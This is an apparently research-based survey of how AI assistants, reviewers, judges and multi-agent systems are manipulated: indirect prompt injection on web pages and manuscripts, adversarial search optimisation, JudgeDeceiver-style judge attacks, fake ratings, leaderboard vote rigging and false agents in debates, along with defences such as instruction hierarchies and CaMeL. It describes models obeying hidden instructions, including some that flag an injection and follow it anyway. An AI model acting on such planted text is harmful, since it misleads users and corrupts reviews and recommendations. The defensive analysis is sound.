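SQL injection exploits a similar flaw in databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, and it has to interpret the language of a page to use the page.

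Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that injected instructions could arrive in retrieved data, which they called *indirect prompt injection*. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code. In one of their demonstrations, Bing's chatbot, then based on GPT-4, followed instructions hidden from the user on an open web page. They warned that such text could make a chatbot misreport a document, hide particular sources or insert advertising. They also found that the model might search for further evidence to support the injected claim, although the user's follow-up questions may have prompted those searches.

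### How often injections succeed, and how common they are

A public competition provides the best recent figures for leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, which were acting as agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. A successful attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken both. The security company Gray Swan has continued the competition, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

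These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. A seller could test wordings in private and publish only one that worked. But the competition measured harmful actions, so its rates don't show how easily an injection could slant a research report.

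#### On the live web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After removing tutorials and articles about the attack, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. (The abstract's total of 15,300 includes results from two other search services, which they queried only for injections.) The true number is probably higher, because a phrase search misses unusual wordings, other languages and pages that show the injection only to AI agents.

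Few of these injections were attempts to influence a recommendation. The researchers classed 8,894 of the 15,387 as disruptive, for example because they told the model to return random numbers. They found 4,093 that tried to stop AI systems from reusing content, 3,096 that tried to expose bots, and only 1,521 that aimed to manipulate the reputation of a product, person or source. Some injections fall into several categories. But 541 injections, all on one website, closely resemble the marrowleaf seller's plan. Each presents its page as the authority on a topic and tells the model to trust no other source and to cite the page.

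Google scanned several versions of the same web archive for prompt injections. Most were pranks, promotion or attempts to deter AI agents, and they showed little technical sophistication. Injections it classed as malicious, which covers data theft and destructive commands, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections they found. They had 13 models summarise the affected pages in four formats, in 5,200 runs overall. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text and 1.1% when given its HTML. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text runs.

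The researchers attribute the difference to what each format preserves. Website owners hide most injections from human visitors, for instance in tiny type or white text on a white background. The HTML code shows that a line is hidden, but conversion to plain text makes it look like any other sentence. Part of the difference also arose because many HTML pages were too long for some models, which then gave no usable answer. In six runs, the model flagged the injection but followed it anyway.

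### Changing how a model weighs its sources

The main experiments on how injections affect a choice between sources date from 2024, and the models and products they tested have changed since. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) set up 50 web pages for fictional cameras, books and news outlets. They asked two commercial search products, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for a recommendation based on these pages. Some pages contained an instruction in tiny white type to recommend only that page's product.

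Without an attack, Bing always recommended two comparable cameras together. When one camera's page contained an instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending the promoted camera every time, so the gap came from recommending the other one less. In a test against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, an instruction raised the recommendation rate of fictional cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

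An instruction can also affect how a model treats pages that the attacker doesn't control. Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on a web page for Bing to cite no news source except a fictional newspaper, the *Nachmittag Post*. This worked in at most 25% of runs, while instructions on a product's own page succeeded in 95–100%. It worked best when the page with the instruction came last in the search results. In 80% of the successful runs, Bing's reply didn't mention that page. The marrowleaf seller could likewise put its instruction on an unrelated herbal blog, and a user who checked the report's citations might never find it.

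The researchers' pages ranked too low for ordinary searches to find, so their requests named the website to search. To check that the attack didn't depend on this, they added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which ranked well. The footnote claimed that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Both products repeated the claim and often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, the top search result.

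If such instructions work, competitors have a reason to use them too. In a test with four competing products, each seller did better by adding an instruction, whatever the others did. But as more sellers added them, every product was recommended less often than when nobody did. Claude 3 Opus, running through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several instructions.

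#### Moving the worst product to the top

Pfrommer and colleagues measured the effect on a full ranking. For each of 50 kinds of product, they gave a model the web pages of eight real products in random order and asked for recommendations. A product scored 8 points if the model mentioned it first, 7 if second, and so on. The researchers then tried to promote the product with the lowest average score. Another language model drafted instructions for that product's page, tested them and improved the most successful ones.

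They expressed each result as a share of the largest possible improvement:

share of possible gain = (score after − score before) / (8 − score before)

A product that rises from 2 points to 7 has gained 5 of a possible 6 points, or 83%. The average share of the possible gain was also 83% for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 76% for Mixtral 8x22 and 96% for Llama 3 70B. Instructions developed against GPT-4 Turbo also worked on Perplexity's Sonar Large Online, with an average of 54%, although the researchers repeated each instruction 15 times on the page.

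The GPT-4 Turbo result shows how an injection differs from persuasive evidence, since a model may follow a document's instructions even if it gives little weight to the document's claims. When the researchers swapped the text of the products' pages, the model's rankings barely changed, because it relied mainly on prior knowledge of the brands. Yet an instruction on a page changed the rankings a lot.

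### Instructions that have to be found first

In both 2024 studies, the page with the instruction was certain or very likely to reach the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the page must first be retrieved. The system retrieved ten product descriptions from an Amazon collection, had a model rerank them and passed the top five to the same model, which recommended three. The attacker edited the description of a product that originally ranked tenth, so without the attack it would not have reached the final step. The table averages the results for two types of retriever.

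| Text added to the product description | Retrieved | Recommended, retrieval guaranteed | Recommended, retrieval not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command to override the task | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' method | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Text in the style of a review, refined by a model | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Text in the style of an argument, refined by a model | 95% | 50% | 54% |
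| Strings optimised by calculation (three methods) | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The fixed command lost the most because it was unrelated to the product and made the description a worse match for the shopper's search. Of the edited descriptions that the system retrieved, only about a third made the top five. The argument-style text did better when the system had to retrieve it, because it repeated the shopper's query, which is also how PoisonedRAG gets its documents retrieved.

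All of these results come from Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers chose partly because it is easy to attack. How the attacks rank is probably more informative than their exact success rates. Direct commands did poorly, and the most successful attacks read more like sales copy.

That also makes them harder to filter. Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, caught nearly all the fixed commands but almost none of the two most successful attacks. After Yin and colleagues trained it on examples of all the attacks, it caught nearly all of them in new descriptions. About 3% of its alarms were false when half the descriptions contained an attack, and about 29% when one in ten did. If injections were as rare as in Khodayari and colleagues' crawl, almost every alarm would be false, but injections may be far more common on topics where sellers compete. The test doesn't show how the detector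 would handle a new kind of attack.

### Defences that separate instructions from data

Other defences try to make the model or the software around it treat everything on a page as data. To test what they can do for a reading agent, suppose the marrowleaf page contains either a command to ignore the hospital reports or a false statement that the hospitals have withdrawn them. Either line could lead the agent to leave the reports out of its answer.

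#### Marking untrusted text

The simplest approach is to mark all text that comes from outside. The software puts a boundary around each retrieved page or inserts a special character between all its words, and the developer instructs the model never to obey marked text. Hines and colleagues proposed a version called *spotlighting* in 2024. Inserting a character throughout the text is safer than marking only its start and end, because an attacker can imitate the end marker and make the rest of the page look like part of the developer's instructions. One of Nestaas and colleagues' injections began by imitating the end of the search data.

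Marking may stop the command, but only if the model follows the developer's rule, which the software doesn't enforce. The model can still rely on the false statement without breaking the rule, because the rule lets it use marked text as information.

#### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. In the *instruction hierarchy* that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer's instructions rank highest, the user's come next, and text from web pages and other tools comes last. The training examples include documents with instructions that conflict with the user's request, and the model learns to answer as if those instructions were absent.

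A model trained in this way should disregard the command, because the user asked for an assessment of the evidence and the command would restrict it. But the false statement doesn't conflict with anything the user or developer wants. Nestaas and colleagues made the same point about their own attacks, some of which contained no instruction. Greatly exaggerated claims in the description of a plugin (an add-on that a chatbot can call) were enough to make a model choose it over its rivals.

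Marking and training both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that a model will refuse a hidden instruction. Tests against a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can change the wording until an attack works. Pulipaka and colleagues' memory attack regained most of its effectiveness once they adapted it to the defence. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve prompt injection once and for all.

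#### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, limits what a deceived model can do rather than depending on the model to resist hidden instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out whether marrowleaf is safe with warfarin and to email the answer to their doctor.

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the web pages. It writes a short program that searches, extracts the findings, looks up the doctor's address and sends the email.
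2. A separate reading model processes the web pages. It can't use any tools and can only return values to the program, such as "interaction: none".
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. Before each action, it checks the values against the developer's rules, which might require the address to come from the user's contacts.

A hidden instruction to send the email to someone else would fail even if the reading model followed it, because that model can't send anything and the address would have the wrong origin. Ordinary software provides this protection, so it doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

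The program determines whether CaMeL also stops the command to ignore the hospital reports. If the program gives the reading model each page separately, an instruction on the seller's page can't affect what the model extracts from the hospitals' pages. If the model receives all the pages together, the instruction can still distort the summary.

The false statement gets through in either case. The reading model correctly extracts what the seller's page states, the program puts it in the summary, and the email goes to the right doctor with a false conclusion. CaMeL isn't meant to prevent this. As Schlichtkrull points out, Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that have "no consequences on the data flow", meaning attacks that don't change which information goes where.

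This design also suits deep research poorly. CaMeL is safe because the program exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, but a deep-research agent chooses many of its searches after reading earlier results. A developer could fix all the searches in advance, making the agent somewhat less useful, or let pages influence later searches, which would give the seller a way to steer them.

CaMeL's record of origins could still help with false content. The record shows that the claim about the withdrawn reports came from the seller's website, so a developer could add a rule that such a claim needs confirmation from the hospitals. But the developer or another part of the system would first have to decide which sources can confirm which claims.

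## Corrupting reviews, ratings and group decisions

An agent that doubts the marrowleaf seller's trial can't examine the patients or repeat the laboratory work, so it can only look for someone better placed to judge. It might check whether the study passed peer review, how buyers rate the product, or what other agents concluded. Each of these is a *peer assessment*, meaning a review, rating, vote or verdict that one person or agent gives on another's work. These assessments are often the only evidence an agent has about quality, so the seller has a reason to corrupt them. It can mislead the reviewer, add false ratings to an average, or get its own agent into the group that decides.

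### Hidden prompts in manuscripts

Scientific peer review is an attractive target because many reviewers now give manuscripts to a language model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers had used AI tools for peer review, often against the rules.

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts, with the instructions in white or microscopic text. In ten, the authors asked only for a positive review, in three they only told the model to recommend acceptance, and in two they did both. In the other three, they supplied an outline for the whole review, including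 which strengths to praise and which trivial faults to mention.

Many of the prompts were identical, so authors probably copied them from one another. Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* traces the practice to a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested hidden prompts as protection against harsh AI reviews.

Some authors said they had only wanted to catch reviewers who broke the rules. Lin doesn't accept this, because a trap could use any instruction that reveals the use of AI, and these prompts all contained instructions that helped the author.

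Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but an author could easily hide a prompt during review and remove it before posting the paper. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) has since reported on hidden prompts in published papers. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics journal article after readers noticed an instruction in its data availability statement. The authors confirmed adding it to the revised manuscript, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*.

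### Whether the prompts worked

*Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested the five wordings from arXiv on GPT-4o. Inserting each one into two papers rejected by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had no measurable effect on the scores. The scores had little room to rise, since GPT-4o gave the two papers averages of 8.3 and 8.0 out of 10 without any hidden prompt.

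The researchers also suspected that the prompts failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request for strengths and weaknesses. So the researchers wrote their own prompts to read like extra preferences from the reviewer, and began each with a marker that chat software uses to open the user's turn. Across 26 rejected papers, the better of two such prompts raised GPT-4o's average score from 7.93 to 9.79. Removing the marker from a different hidden instruction, tested on two papers, cut its success rate from 90–95% to 0–5%.

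*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested ten models as reviewers of 1,000 ICLR submissions. One injection praised the submission and asked for high scores, and another did the reverse. The table shows how often six of the models gave a rating on the "accept" side of the scale. Human reviewers did so 43% of the time.

| Model | No injection | Favourable injection | Unfavourable injection |
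|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The hidden text controlled Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict almost completely, as the unfavourable injection shows. The favourable injection raised its acceptance rate by just 6 points, so a test of that injection alone could suggest that the model was hard to influence. The two models at the bottom barely reacted, but they also failed to follow the review form, and more than half of their ratings were numbers that the form doesn't allow. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate.

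GPT-5-mini looked much more resistant in a larger test. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) hid an instruction like those on arXiv in 1,441 papers, and the model's average rating rose only from 6.86 to 7.21. The human average was 5.70. The set-up probably explains much of the difference from Keuper's result. Keuper put the injection directly before the paper's text, while Zhu, Xiong and colleagues hid theirs in the PDF and told the model to be critical.

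More specific instructions worked better. GPT-5-mini never gave a perfect 10 without hidden text, but it gave one to 30% of the papers when hidden text asked for that score. Another instruction made it list only one weakness in 30% of reviews. The older GPT-4o-mini followed the first instruction in 57% of cases and the second in 81%.

The reviewer's instructions could affect scores just as much. When Zhu, Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini reference papers for each score, it rated half of the ICLR papers 8. When they told it to act as a very tough reviewer, that share fell to 7%.

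#### Newer models

Several of the same researchers then tested 12 models on 898 papers in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They hid the instruction with an altered font, so a human reader sees a harmless line, such as a copyright notice, but the underlying text is the instruction. They looked only at papers that a model had scored below 8 without the injection. The table gives ranges across three conferences.

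| Model | Papers scored below 8 without injection | Share of these whose score rose | Share of these that reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88–97% | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53–100% | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13–44% | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14–48% | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6–29% | 36–78% | 25–68% |

The Gemini models were far easier to manipulate than GPT-5.4, but the last column overstates what an author would gain. At the 2025 conference, Gemini 3 Flash gave scores of 8 or more to about 87% of papers without any injection. The injection lifted 62.6% of the remaining 13.3%, or about 8% of all papers. For GPT-5.4, some of the small increases may be due to chance, because the experiment had no comparison with harmless hidden text.

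Repeating an instruction made little difference in either of these studies. The best place to put it is less clear. With GPT-5-mini, the first page worked slightly better than the middle, while with Gemini 3 Flash, the end of the paper worked best.

### Finding hidden text, and using it as a trap

A journal can look for hidden text by using software to compare the text stored in a file with the text read from an image of the page. Words that appear only in the file are suspicious. This should also expose the altered font, because the image shows the copyright notice and the file contains something else. In the paper *ChatGPT*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) describe PhantomLint, a tool of this kind that its developers tried on more than 3,000 documents with very few false alarms. The paper adds a second check that makes small edits to the input and looks for unusually large changes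 in the review.

If the reviewing software reads only an image of the page, hidden text never reaches the model. In Keuper's tests, ChatGPT's file upload passed on white and tiny text, while Gemini's web service did not. But hidden white text influenced Gemini in Collu and colleagues' experiments, so one test of a service doesn't reliably show how it will behave later. Searching for typical phrases is even less reliable. When Collu and colleagues disguised the keywords of one instruction with hyphens or look-alike letters, it still worked in 79% of trials, compared with 93% without the disguise.

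Conference organisers have used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who use AI. The machine-learning conference ICML hid an instruction in every paper submitted to its 2026 meeting, telling language models to include two chosen phrases in their reviews. In tests before the deadline, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). The hidden instruction caught 506 reviewers who were not allowed to use AI. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes ICML as saying it removed 51 of them because more than half of their reviews appeared to be machine-written. ICML also rejected just under 500 papers over violations of the policy, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

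Traps can also mislead human reviewers. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used one in 2026. A reviewer who noticed the hidden text initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that he withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper.

ICML's success rate is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's apparent resistance. One possible explanation is that newer models have learned to ignore instructions that override the user's request or look self-serving, but still follow harmless ones that seem compatible with the request. The tests can't confirm this explanation because they used different instructions and perhaps different models. If it is right, an attacker could exploit this behavior by asking for something that looks equally harmless, such as extra attention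 to one part of the evidence.

### Better scores without an instruction

An author who fears detection can improve the presentation instead of inserting an instruction. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) tested abstracts reworded to please an AI reviewer, with the scientific content unchanged. The strongest version raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It succeeded for about 38% of papers overall and for more than half of those that the AI reviewer had initially recommended rejecting. Each attack took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

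The GPT-5.4 result is notable because models of that family mostly resisted the hidden instruction. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that even a single rewrite by a language model, without any tuning against the reviewer, can raise scores. The paper calls this "paper laundering" and points out that it breaks no current conference rule, since authors may openly use AI to polish their writing. Detectors for hidden text can't catch it, because the rewrite doesn't rely on hidden text.

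This is close to a content attack, although the rewritten paper can be free of false statements. It works because the AI reviewer mistakes good presentation for good science. *When AI reviews science* (2026) lists related methods, such as adding formulas that look rigorous or stating conclusions more strongly than the results allow. The marrowleaf seller could write up its invented trial this way and then advertise the favourable AI review.

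### Attacks on AI judges

AI reviewers are one example of *LLM-as-a-judge*, the practice of using a language model to grade text or pick the best of several answers. Developers use these judges to compare models and to provide rewards during training. An agent may use one to decide which search results or subagent reports to keep.

An early attack, JudgeDeceiver, appeared in 2024 in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* by Shi, Yuan and colleagues. The attacker submits one of several candidate answers and adds a string of text that makes the judge choose it. Since the attacker can't see the competing answers, the method first generates stand-ins for them. It then changes the string token by token to reduce a combined penalty:

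L = L_aligned + α · L_enhancement + β · L_perplexity

The first term is small when the judge is likely to produce the full verdict the attacker wants. The second focuses on the part of the verdict that names the attacker's answer, so the attack works wherever that answer appears in the list. The third penalises text that looks like gibberish, which a perplexity filter might catch. α and β set the balance between the three terms. These calculations require access to the judge's internals, so the researchers used small open-weight models.

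Later attacks fooled AI judges without even answering the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that a "null model", which returned the same irrelevant text whatever the question, could reach a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. The text exploited the format in which the judge received the answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that judges sometimes marked an answer correct when it was only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Developers can retrain a judge to resist a particular trick, but the peer-review experiments suggest that ordinary, polished prose can also earn undeserved points, and it is harder to train a judge to ignore that.

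### False ratings

Corrupting a score can be much simpler, because the adversary doesn't have to persuade anyone. Suppose marrowleaf has 40 honest ratings that average 3.0 out of 5, and the seller adds ten false fives from accounts it controls. The new average is

(40 × 3.0 + 10 × 5) / 50 = 170 / 50 = 3.4

More generally, if n honest ratings have an average of m, then k false ratings of value s move the average by

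shift = k / (n + k) × (s − m)

Here the false ratings make up a fifth of the total and lie 2 points above the honest average, so they shift the average by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The same ten ratings would move an average based on 400 honest ones by only about 0.05. New and obscure products are therefore the easiest to promote. The seller would need many more false fives to reach a higher average, 40 for 4.0 and 120 for 4.5.

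False ratings can also hurt a competitor. If a rival product has 40 honest ratings that average 4.0, ten false ratings of 1, the lowest score, would pull its average down to 3.4. The seller would then have used 20 false ratings in all to erase a one-point difference between the products.

Using the median (the middle rating) instead of the average doesn't always solve the problem. If the 40 honest ratings include eight of each score from 1 to 5, the median is 3. Adding ten false fives raises it to 4, a larger change than in the average. If most honest buyers had chosen 3, the median would have stayed at 3. An agent that sees only a single summary number can't distinguish these cases, so it needs the full distribution and preferably some evidence about who the raters are.

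The calculation assumes that the site counts every account equally. *When AI reviews science* lists coordinated attacks through multiple fake accounts among the threats to AI review systems too. Requiring a purchase or a verified identity makes each false rating more expensive, but nobody can tell from a score alone whether it came from ten satisfied customers or ten Sybil identities.

### Vote rigging on model leaderboards

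Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by votes. A user asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns many such votes into scores, using a rule like the one for chess ratings:

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the models' scores. Two models with equal scores should each win half of their contests, while one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

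Voting-based leaderboards hide the models' names to prevent favouritism. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that an attacker can still identify, with more than 95% accuracy, which model wrote an answer, and so can consistently vote for or against a chosen model. In their simulations, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

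Collecting those votes is slow if the attacker votes only in contests that include the chosen model. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues counted more than 190 models on the site. If every pair were equally likely, one model would appear in about 1% of contests, so an attacker would need roughly 95,000 contests to cast a thousand votes on it.

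They found that an attacker can raise a model's rank more quickly by also voting against its close rivals when they face other models, because a model's rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. Neither group tested the attack on the live ranking, where login requirements, limits on voting and checks for unusual patterns could make rigging harder.

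An agent that reads such a ranking sees only the result, so it might report that one model leads another even when a few hundred votes could reverse their order.

### False agents in a vote

Developers often have several agents answer the same question, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each honest agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often the majority is right.

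| Group | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest agents | 84% |
| Four honest agents and one that always votes wrong | 65% |
| Three honest agents and two that always vote wrong | 34% |
| Four honest agents and one that always votes wrong, with honest accuracy lowered to 60% | 48% |

A single false agent removes the whole benefit of voting, because the group's 65% accuracy is lower than that of one honest agent alone. The bottom row shows how discussion could increase the damage. In a silent vote, the false agent controls only one of the five votes, but if it speaks first and makes each of the others slightly less accurate, the group does worse than a coin toss.

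Honest agents are also rarely independent. *POIROT* (2026) cites classical results showing that a majority's advantage shrinks when votes are correlated, and that people who see earlier judgements can fall into an *informational cascade*. In a cascade, each person sensibly gives weight to the apparent agreement of those who came before, so later votes reveal little about what the voters themselves know. Five subagents that report on marrowleaf one after another could fall into a cascade if the first happened to read the seller's page.

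### How discussion changes the result

In *multi-agent debate*, agents propose answers, read one another's reasoning and revise over several rounds. Du and colleagues introduced the method and found that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Later experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from having several answers to count.

Choi and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Debate or Vote* (2025) after comparing debate with simple majority voting on seven sets of questions. They also modelled debate as a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. In their model, a round of discussion may move an agent towards or away from the right answer, but the average change is zero.

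*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the reasons an agent might change its answer. Being asked to reconsider may be enough to change it, so the experimenters first have the agent reconsider alone. They then show it the other agents' answers, and in another condition their full reasoning as well. An agent has conformed if it keeps its answer when alone but adopts a peer's after seeing only the peer's answer. If it changes only after reading the reasoning, an argument may have persuaded it.

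On exam questions where the agents disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.17% after each agent reflected alone and 45.87% after the agents read one another's reasoning. But the majority was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions, and exchanging reasoning used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy can rise without improving the group's decision, as when three of five agents are right and persuade the other two. Individual accuracy then rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority vote was already correct.

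*Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues' finding that weak models corrected only 3.6% of mistaken stances during debates, and interprets this as agents giving up correct judgements to join the majority. Weng and colleagues' *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that the size of the majority and the length of the interaction influence conformity.

Confidence can mislead a group too. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), Agarwal and Khanna had one agent give a true answer and another argue forcefully for a false one, while a third instance of the same model judged. The judge often chose the false answer, and was often confident in its error. All five models tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that trying to reduce conformity by giving more weight to confident agents can make the problem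 worse, because confidence doesn't reliably indicate correct reasoning. An adversary can also instruct its agent to sound certain.

#### When one participant is false

A false agent has a further advantage in discussion because it never changes its answer. In a simplified discussion, one honest agent at each step copies the answer of a randomly chosen peer. The group could normally settle on either answer, but if one member always repeats the false answer, the group will settle on that one if the process continues long enough. Real agents also weigh arguments and usually stop after a few rounds, so this example shows which way a false agent pushes the group but not how strongly.

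*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of false arguments on 108 realistic tasks. A planning agent divided up the work, several agents exchanged messages in rounds, and a final agent wrote the answer. The researchers introduced the false arguments in the first round by altering one agent's standing instructions, corrupting one agent's tool, or planting the arguments in a database that all the agents shared.

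The average task success rate fell from 87.47% to 67.70%. The final answers' agreement with the adversary's goal rose from 1.28 to 4.71 on a scale from 0 to 10. Two of the three attacks needed only one compromised agent, and the third needed none because it relied on planted text that the honest agents could retrieve. An AI judge scored all the results, so its errors could affect these figures.

The way agents are connected also affects how much damage faulty ones do. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues compared a chain of agents, a flat group and a hierarchy with one agent above two others. Faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in the hierarchy, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two. A lead agent that receives reports from several subagents can compare them, whereas an agent in a chain may receive only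 what the previous one passed on. A hierarchy offers much less protection if the adversary manipulates the lead agent.

Li, Mi and colleagues propose a defence, ARGUS, that inspects messages between agents. It starts with the connections that carry the most traffic between different parts of the group. After each round, it infers what false conclusion someone may be promoting and checks messages that resemble it. A corrective agent then rewrites the suspect messages. ARGUS raised the agents' success rate under attack by about 10%, at best recovering roughly half of the loss caused by the attack.

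The test may also have favoured the defence. The researchers defined misinformation as content that contradicts a well-trained model's existing knowledge, so the corrective agent could probably identify much of it from its training. That training would include nothing about a newly invented marrowleaf trial.

#### When discussion helps

Discussion is most likely to correct an error when the agents hold different evidence and share it. Suppose two subagents have read the seller's page and a third has found the hospital reports. If they only voted on their conclusions, they would find marrowleaf safe by two to one. If the third agent shares the reports, the others can see that patients bled and that their own two findings came from one company. Discussion also helps with calculations, because any agent can check a correct step once another has pointed it out.

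If the agents exchange only verdicts, the third sees that the other two disagree with it and may change its answer. Sharing full reasoning is safer, but the false agent can also supply reasoning, along with a claim that the hospitals have withdrawn their reports. A developer can limit the damage by recording each agent's answer and sources before the discussion starts. The lead agent can then check whether an agent changed its answer after seeing new evidence or only after another agent insisted.

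## Manipulation found outside the laboratory

Researchers who plant a document themselves can trace its effect on an AI's answer. On the live web, someone who catches a chatbot repeating a falsehood often doesn't know who published it or whether that person had AI in mind. The hidden prompts in scientific manuscripts are an exception because they address an AI reviewer, whereas a false phone number could be meant for any reader, human or AI.

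The known cases differ in what they can prove. Some are demonstrations, in which a person publishes a harmless lie and checks whether AI products repeat it. These show that an attack is possible but not that anyone uses it to do harm. To prove that a campaign exists, investigators need evidence that someone deliberately published false material for AI systems to pick up. In many cases they know only that an agent passed on harmful material, which may have been written for search engines or for people.

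### A hot-dog champion and an invented brand

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain describes spending 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website, titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", in which he ranked himself first. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes him admitting that every word was a lie, including the South Dakota championship on which he based the ranking. He invented some of his rivals, and the others were colleagues who had agreed to appear. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT were repeating his claim to be the best. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

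Probably no other website ranks technology journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat, so a search on the subject was likely to return Germain's page and little or nothing that contradicted it. The test shows that a single page can be enough to sway a model's answer when nobody else has written about the subject, as with a marrowleaf seller who invents a "Harlow score". It doesn't show what one page can do on a subject that other sources cover.

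It also doesn't give a success rate, and a few answers aren't enough to estimate one reliably. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that when the marketing agency Fractl asked AI models the same question twice, roughly half of the recommended brands changed. The models Fractl tested recommended a fictional company in "up to 100%" of test runs, but that is the highest figure, not the average.

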